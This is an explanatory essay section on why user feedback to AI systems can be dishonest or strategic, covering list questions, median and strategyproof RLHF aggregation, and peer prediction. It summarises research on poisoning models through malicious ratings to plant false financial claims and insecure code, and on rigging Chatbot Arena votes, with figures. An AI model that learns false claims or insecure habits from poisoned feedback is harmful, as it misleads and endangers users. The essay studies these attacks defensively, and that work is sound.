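The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency, and Penney's analysis became evidence in the case. The US Department of Justice hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) objects that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before anyone had read the leaks. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may explain the peak.

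A peak in views just before June 2013 can make the method record a drop even if nobody has become afraid. Suppose a group of articles gets 100 views a month from January 2012, jumps to 130 in April 2013, falls to 115 in May and returns to 100 in June. The best straight line through the months before June slopes upwards and predicts about 110 views for June, so the method would record a drop of 9 percent. To produce a 30 percent drop this way, views would have to more than double in April, so only a very large peak could explain Penney's whole result.

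Salzberg also found that the 48 articles didn't rise and fall together, and that the comparison articles had behaved differently even before June, which makes them a poor guide to what would have happened without the leaks. Views through 2018 showed no lasting decline, even after he corrected for people reading on their phones. (Penney had counted only desktop views. The move to phones was gradual, so it could explain a downward trend better than a sudden drop.)

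Penney's study is therefore reasonable evidence that some people avoided these subjects for a while, but weak evidence for the 30 percent figure. It also concerns reading under government surveillance, whereas a person rating an assistant has already asked the sensitive question and is only deciding whether to draw attention to it.

### Anonymity and indirect questions

Researchers can tell whether a remedy makes people more honest only if they know the truth about each person. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared people's answers with official records or other independent evidence. In Uganda, 85 percent of businesses that had evaded tax denied it, but in Norway, 96 percent of people's answers about whether they had voted matched electoral records.

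People may hide the truth because they fear practical consequences, fear what others will think, or don't want to admit something to themselves. Anonymity can help with the first two, but it can't get someone to report that they rely on an assistant for company if they don't want to believe it.

Anonymity works only if people believe in it, and they have reason to doubt it because a postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. Stressing anonymity can also make a question seem more dangerous. Removing the human listener may be more useful. In a Norwegian election study, 4.2 percent of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 percent of those who answered online. This fits Anthropic's impression that people confided more in Claude than they would in an ordinary interview.

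**List questions** hide each person's answer inside a total. Half the participants see three harmless statements, such as "I own a pet", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, the sensitive statement must be true of about half the people. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method to study cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates.

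List questions usually produce more admissions than direct ones, but some of those admissions are false. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked the method against the truth about each person, and in both it was less accurate than asking directly. In the Ugandan study, the rate of false admissions rose from 5 to about 18 percent, apparently because people found the task confusing.

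Coin-flip surveys have the same problem. In one set of experiments, fewer than 23 percent of participants trusted the method to keep them fully anonymous, although more than 79 percent said they completely understood the instructions. Explaining a privacy guarantee well may therefore not be enough to make people trust it.

Distrust badly distorts the estimate because the method relies on people whose true answer is no saying yes when the coin flip requires it. In the earlier example, 20 percent of users had asked about a secret medical problem, and 35 percent should have said yes. If one in ten of those who should say yes says no to be safe, only 31.5 percent say yes, and the estimate falls from 20 to 13 percent. If three in ten do so, the estimate drops below zero. Bursztyn and colleagues report that real surveys have produced impossible negative results like this.

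**Questions about other people** are simpler, and asking people how their friends would vote has produced good election forecasts. But people know more about their friends' politics than about what strangers type into a chatbot. If a company asked users how often others rely on its assistant for emotional support, their answers would mostly reflect what they had read in the news.

### Keeping feedback away from enforcement

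A company could also promise never to use feedback to punish the person who sent it. Anthropic provides some of this protection by separating feedback from the user's ID and other conversations. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend the strongest available anonymity when people fear practical consequences, which supports this separation. But none of the remedies they review is a promise not to punish, so the effect of such a promise on candour is unknown.

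The company could easily test the promise by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how many people in each half send feedback about sensitive subjects. More feedback would be a good sign, but the company would also have to check that the extra reports were accurate, since list questions produced more admissions but worse results. The promise might also alarm people who hadn't thought of feedback as a risk.

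An absolute promise never to act on what a rated conversation contains would be hard to keep. If a reviewer finds a believable plan to kill someone, most people would want the company to act, and the law may require it. A company could make a narrower promise, such as that a rating will never trigger a check that wouldn't have happened anyway. That would be honest, but it may not reassure a frightened user much.

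Sending less data would reduce the risk to the user. The feedback form could let users choose whether to send the whole conversation, only the rated reply, or only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company would lose useful context. For example, it couldn't tell that the assistant had left a job out of a cover letter without seeing the original. But if a user would otherwise send nothing, a thumbs-down alone is still useful.

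### Why more answers don't help

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and 2 percent of them ask about something that could get them into trouble, such as working without a visa. The assistant gives seriously wrong answers to 60 percent of these people and to 5 percent of everyone else. When the company surveys its users, only 0.1 percent of the at-risk group responds, compared with 1 percent of everyone else.

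| | All users | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10,000,000 | 98,200 |
| Share who got a seriously wrong answer | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Share of those wrong answers that went to people at risk | 20% | 2.4% |

The total is only one point too low, but the worst problem has almost disappeared from the results. A company that fixes problems in order of complaint count would probably fix this one last.

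The usual margin of error would be about 0.14 points, so the company would be very confident in the wrong number. A random sample of about 590 people who all answered honestly would typically come just as close to the truth. Ten times as many responses would shrink the margin of error to about 0.04 points, but the estimate would still be off by one point. A larger sample doesn't correct for lying either. A survey of ten times as many Ugandan businesses would have included ten times as many tax evaders, but 85 percent of them would still have denied it.

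Splitting the results by subject would help in this example, because 120 of the 200 at-risk people who responded had received a wrong answer, and a rate of 60 percent would stand out. Reweighting could then correct the total, but only if the people who responded resembled those who didn't, and someone who lost a job after following bad advice may be the least willing to report it. The company would also need to know which responses came from people who had asked about visas, and those people may have been afraid to reveal that.

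## Feedback given to steer the result

People with nothing to fear can still have a reason to misreport, because their feedback helps determine what the assistant does next. Suppose five colleagues share an assistant, and each reports, on a scale from 0 to 10, how cautious it should be. Their ideal levels are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The system uses the mean of their reports, which is 5 if everyone is honest. If the person who wants 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.8, much closer to that person's ideal.

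The others can exaggerate too. If the two who want less caution report 0 and the two who want more report 10, the mean returns to 5. Nobody has gained anything, but the reports now show a group split between extremes, even though four of the five wanted something between 2 and 6. Users who rate answers can exaggerate similarly by giving a thumbs-down to every answer slightly bolder than they would like.

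The system could use the median instead, which is the middle report in order of size.

| What the person who wants 6 does | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports 10 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Reports 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Reports 6 and opens two more accounts that report 10 | 6.4 | 6 |

Someone who wants more than the median can change it only by reporting less than the median, which moves it the wrong way. The reverse is true for someone who wants less. This protects the result only if each person reports once. The median also doesn't reflect how far people's ideals are from it. If the ideals were 3, 3, 3, 9 and 9, the median would be 3, and the two people who want 9 would have no influence on it.

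In a large population, one person gains little by lying under either rule. If one of a million users reports 10 instead of 6, the mean moves by 0.000004. Lying is therefore most worthwhile when few people report, when the assistant adapts to each user separately, or when many people act together.

### Why most rules reward some lies

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no voting rule solves this problem in general. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Every such rule either always picks one particular person's favourite or sometimes lets someone get a better result by lying.

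The Borda count, which standard reward training resembles, is one of the rules that reward lying. In the earlier example about a short story, balanced comments won even though 55 percent of people preferred severe ones. That majority could make the severe comments win by claiming to like the balanced ones least. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators who understand the aggregation rule have a reason to misreport their preferences.

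The theorem no longer applies if a company gives up one of its conditions. With only two options, users can't gain by lying in a majority vote. A company can also pick one user at random and follow that person's preference, which is the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). Users can't gain by lying here either, because a user's report matters only if that user is picked, and then it decides the result. But if 2 percent of users want something harmful, the assistant will provide it 2 percent of the time.

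The theorem doesn't apply to the median because the proof assumes that people can hold any ranking. The median requires preferences to be single-peaked, which means that each person has one ideal point on a line and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction.

Preferences about caution aren't always single-peaked. Someone might most want the assistant to refuse questions about drug doses (10), accept full answers as second best (0), and like vague half-answers least (5). If two other people report 0 and 5, an honest report of 10 makes the median 5. Reporting 0 instead makes the median 0, which this person prefers to 5.

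### Training that doesn't reward lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training from comparisons. In its model, several labelers compare pairs of answers that the developer has chosen. Each labeler scores an answer by adding up its features, such as detail and warmth, using their own weights. A dishonest labeler chooses as if they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other labelers do, choosing honestly gives each labeler at least as good a result, on average, as choosing dishonestly.

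One of their examples shows how a labeler can gain by lying. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A wins because its total value to them is 1, compared with 0.75 for B. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A appears to have no value to them. Its total falls to 0.5, and B wins with 0.75. The first labeler gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

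Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two existing methods for handling diverse preferences reward lies like this. With one of them, a single dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

Preventing such lies can also make the result worse. A proof based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k labelers can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible average value, however much data it has. Suppose each of ten labelers has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and one more answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that always follows one labeler delivers an average of 0.1, while the shared answer would give 0.99. Real labelers usually have more in common than this, so the typical loss should be much smaller.

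To do better, they assume that the assistant can adjust each feature independently, for example by being warmer without being less detailed. Their method then works in four steps:

1. It estimates each labeler's weights from that person's choices.
2. It works out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those choices.
3. It takes the median weight for each feature across all the labelers. Because each person's weights are uncertain, this produces a range of possible medians.
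4. It chooses the assistant whose value is highest under the least favourable medians in that range.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating people's weights can shift the median and give someone a small reason to lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a labeler can gain by lying is

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. The number κ is smaller when those comparisons cover more of the ways the assistant could behave. Making four times as many comparisons halves the limit.

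If everyone is honest, the result falls short of the best average by at most about

√(d/k) + ck√(d/n),

where c depends on how well the comparisons cover the best assistant's behaviour. Going from 100 labelers to 1,000 shrinks the first term by about two thirds but makes the second ten times as large, unless each person also makes 100 times as many comparisons.

This guarantee suits a small panel of annotators much better than a consumer product, where millions of people each leave a few ratings. The method also has to link each person's ratings, which reduces privacy. The first term relies on the median being close to the mean. If 70 percent of people give information about college aid a weight of 0 and 30 percent give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.3 but the median is 0, and adding more people won't change that. The method would then ignore the low-income students who need the information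 most.

### Evidence that people try to train algorithms

These proofs show when people have a reason to lie, but not whether they do. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour to influence a recommender (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions each. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the researchers were studying the general population's tastes.

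Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest were told neither. The player chose songs at random throughout, so the songs couldn't explain differences between the groups.

People who heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who heard about listening time. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and also skipped more songs within five seconds.

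People who were told about listening time used the buttons less than people who were told nothing, even though the instructions about listening time didn't mention the buttons. Some participants may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted, but that would not easily explain this difference.

However, most of these extra clicks may have reflected what people really liked. Someone who presses "like" more often because it counts for more may just be expressing the same taste more clearly. The researchers had no independent record of what people thought of each song, so they couldn't count false likes.

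In a survey afterwards, some participants described misreporting. One wanted more punk music, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, to keep similar ones from filling their feeds. About 47 percent described trying to influence algorithms outside the experiment, but this figure is rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs.

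This behaviour can also make A/B test results misleading. If a new recommender makes worse suggestions, people may click "like" more often to correct it, and the company may take the extra clicks as a sign of success.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) found that people will give up money to train an AI. In the first experiment, 213 people responded to offers to split $10, some from other people and some from an AI. If they rejected an offer, neither side got anything. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI they would meet later rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other participants did, but responded to fairer offers in about the same way.

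This is closer to a strategic report, because some of these people would apparently have accepted the money if they hadn't been training anything. But rejecting $3 cost them less than a cent on average, because participants received only 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24. The training group also saw a webcam icon in every round, which may have made them feel watched.

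The same researchers reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when only others would face that AI. They kept doing this in a later session, when they knew their choices wouldn't train anything. A company therefore can't assume that people will return to their normal behaviour as soon as it stops learning from them.

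### What is known about assistants

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. There are individual cases, including the users who praised models for complying with improper requests. In 2016, Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, within 16 hours of launching it because users had deliberately taught it to make racist and sexist remarks. Neither case shows how often ordinary users give false ratings.

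The campaign to keep GPT-4o gave users another opportunity to steer the result. After the protests in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would consider how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Subscribers who wanted to save it therefore had a reason to use it even for tasks that a newer model did better. There is no evidence that they did this on a significant scale. Much of the pressure was public, and people who signed a petition for something they wanted weren't reporting strategically. Wu found 6,262 posts about petitions and other collective action, about 11 percent of those with a clear theme.

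A company could adapt the music experiment by telling a random half of users that their ratings would shape their own future answers, and the other half that their ratings were for research. Both groups would rate the same answers, and the company could compare their ratings with private opinions from people who had no influence on the assistant.

The results could create a dilemma for designers of feedback forms. Explaining how ratings are used may encourage people to leave one, but it also tells them how to influence the result. In the music experiment, a short explanation changed people's behaviour considerably.

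### Acting together

Researchers use the term algorithmic collective action for people coordinating their actions to steer a model. It need not be malicious. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that music fans could get lesser-known artists recommended more often by coordinating changes to their playlists. Changing one playlist had little effect, and the coordinated changes left most other listeners' recommendations largely unchanged.

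Campaigns to steer aggregated feedback can be hard to organise because supporters benefit whether or not they take part, a problem that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) calls free-riding.

Differential privacy limits the effect of one false report, but the protection weakens quickly as more people submit them. At ε = 0.1, one added report can make a result up to 1.11 times as likely, and 100 can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely.

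### Feedback that plants false content

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied malicious feedback from someone with only an ordinary user's access, who can write requests and rate answers but can't edit the training data. They mixed malicious ratings with ordinary feedback, trained small open models on the mixture, and tested whether the models had learned false claims or insecure programming habits.

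In one test, a model had to choose between a correct statement and a false piece of financial news. It chose the false one 34 percent of the time before training and 73 percent of the time after training on 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, because ordinary ratings are mostly about other subjects and don't contradict the false claim.

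Malicious feedback had less effect when the models wrote their own answers. With up to a few thousand examples in total, they generally didn't repeat the false news or invented facts. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, false content appeared in 16 percent of answers. It was much easier to make the models write insecure code, which appeared in 60 percent of answers after training on 200 malicious examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

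Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem. But the models had about 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading assistants have, and the researchers couldn't test the safeguards of commercial products. The results show that a feedback system without defences is vulnerable, but they don't show that anyone could do this to ChatGPT. The researchers contacted major providers about the problem.

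A company could limit how much one account's ratings count, look for bursts of similar feedback on one subject, and check factual claims separately before training. But a real fault can also cause a burst of similar feedback, so the company would have to avoid discarding genuine complaints.

### Rigging a public ranking

Votes on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard described earlier, affect developers' reputations, so a developer may have much more to gain from false votes than an ordinary user. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used a simulation based on past votes to estimate how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. Moving a model from second place to first took about 700 false votes, and moving another from fifth to first took about 3,100. Because the site chooses which models to show, an attacker would have needed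 about 45,000 interactions to cast the votes in the first case and about 206,000 in the second.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds of rigged votes could be enough to raise a model's rank, even among about 1.7 million real ones. The effort required depends on the model and how close its rivals are.

Both teams told Chatbot Arena's operators about the problem in 2024 and ran their experiments offline. As of January 2025, the operators knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking. The site already had bot protection, limited how fast people could vote, checked for suspicious users and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. According to the first team's analysis, such defences make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues also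 tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones were still needed.

Logins address the weakness in the median example, where one person opened two extra accounts. But they make voting less anonymous, which may discourage people who worry about being identified.

### Paying for honest opinions

A company could also try to pay people for honest feedback, but it can't check an opinion against a correct answer. Paying people when their ratings agree with others' can still reward dishonesty. Suppose 80 percent of an assistant's answers are good, and people like 90 percent of the good answers and 30 percent of the bad ones. Someone who dislikes an answer should still expect 52 percent of other people to like it, so they would earn slightly more by falsely giving it a thumbs-up.

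Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, treats each rating as a forecast of someone else's rating and pays the rater for accuracy. For example, a thumbs-up might count as a forecast that the next person has an 85 percent chance of liking the answer, and a thumbs-down as a forecast of 52 percent. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error, someone who dislikes the answer earns 0.75 on average for an honest thumbs-down and 0.64 for a false thumbs-up.

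This works only if the company knows these percentages, users share the same beliefs, and each person expects the others to be honest. Honesty also isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone always clicks thumbs-up, the ratings are useless, but each person earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 when everyone is honest.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the company to know the percentages. It asks people for their own opinion and for a prediction of how many others share it. It then rewards accurate predictions and opinions that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an opinion is

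log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If people predict that 20 percent will call the assistant too cautious and 30 percent do, each of those people scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If everyone else says it isn't too cautious, they score log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the assistant too cautious will usually expect that opinion to be more common than other people predict, and so expects to score best by reporting it. This argument assumes many respondents who share the same background beliefs and draw the same conclusion from the same opinion. Such similarity is doubtful when an assistant has users in many countries and occupations. As with peer prediction, each person must also expect the others to be honest.

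The evidence is mixed. In a 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a truth-serum score affected a donation to charity. But as the studies of list questions showed, more admissions aren't necessarily more accurate ones. A badly chosen payment can also make honest people less honest. In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, participants often coordinated on uninformative answers under peer prediction, while most were truthful without it.

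*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relates these methods to training from human feedback, but they would be awkward to use in a consumer product. Usually only the user has seen the answer about their cover letter, so there is no other rating to compare with theirs unless the company shows the answer to someone else. The truth serum also adds a question to a form that few people complete. Payment would attract people who rate answers only for the money, including people with several accounts.

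Both methods also assume that people care only about the payment. Someone who wants to change the assistant has another reason to lie, and the payment would have to outweigh it. A small payment might be enough for one user among millions, but not for a developer trying to climb a public ranking.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism addresses this motive by charging people for the harm their reports cause others. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to comparisons between options. In the example about detail and warmth, the dishonest labeler gained 0.25 and the other labeler lost 0.5 as a result, so charging the dishonest labeler 0.5 would make the lie unprofitable. Using the mechanism in an ordinary assistant would require charging some users for their feedback.

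A company could instead give more influence to people who rate honestly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a system in which truthful workers gain more influence or payment over time. This suits workers who return regularly, but someone who leaves one rating a year has no record to base their influence on.
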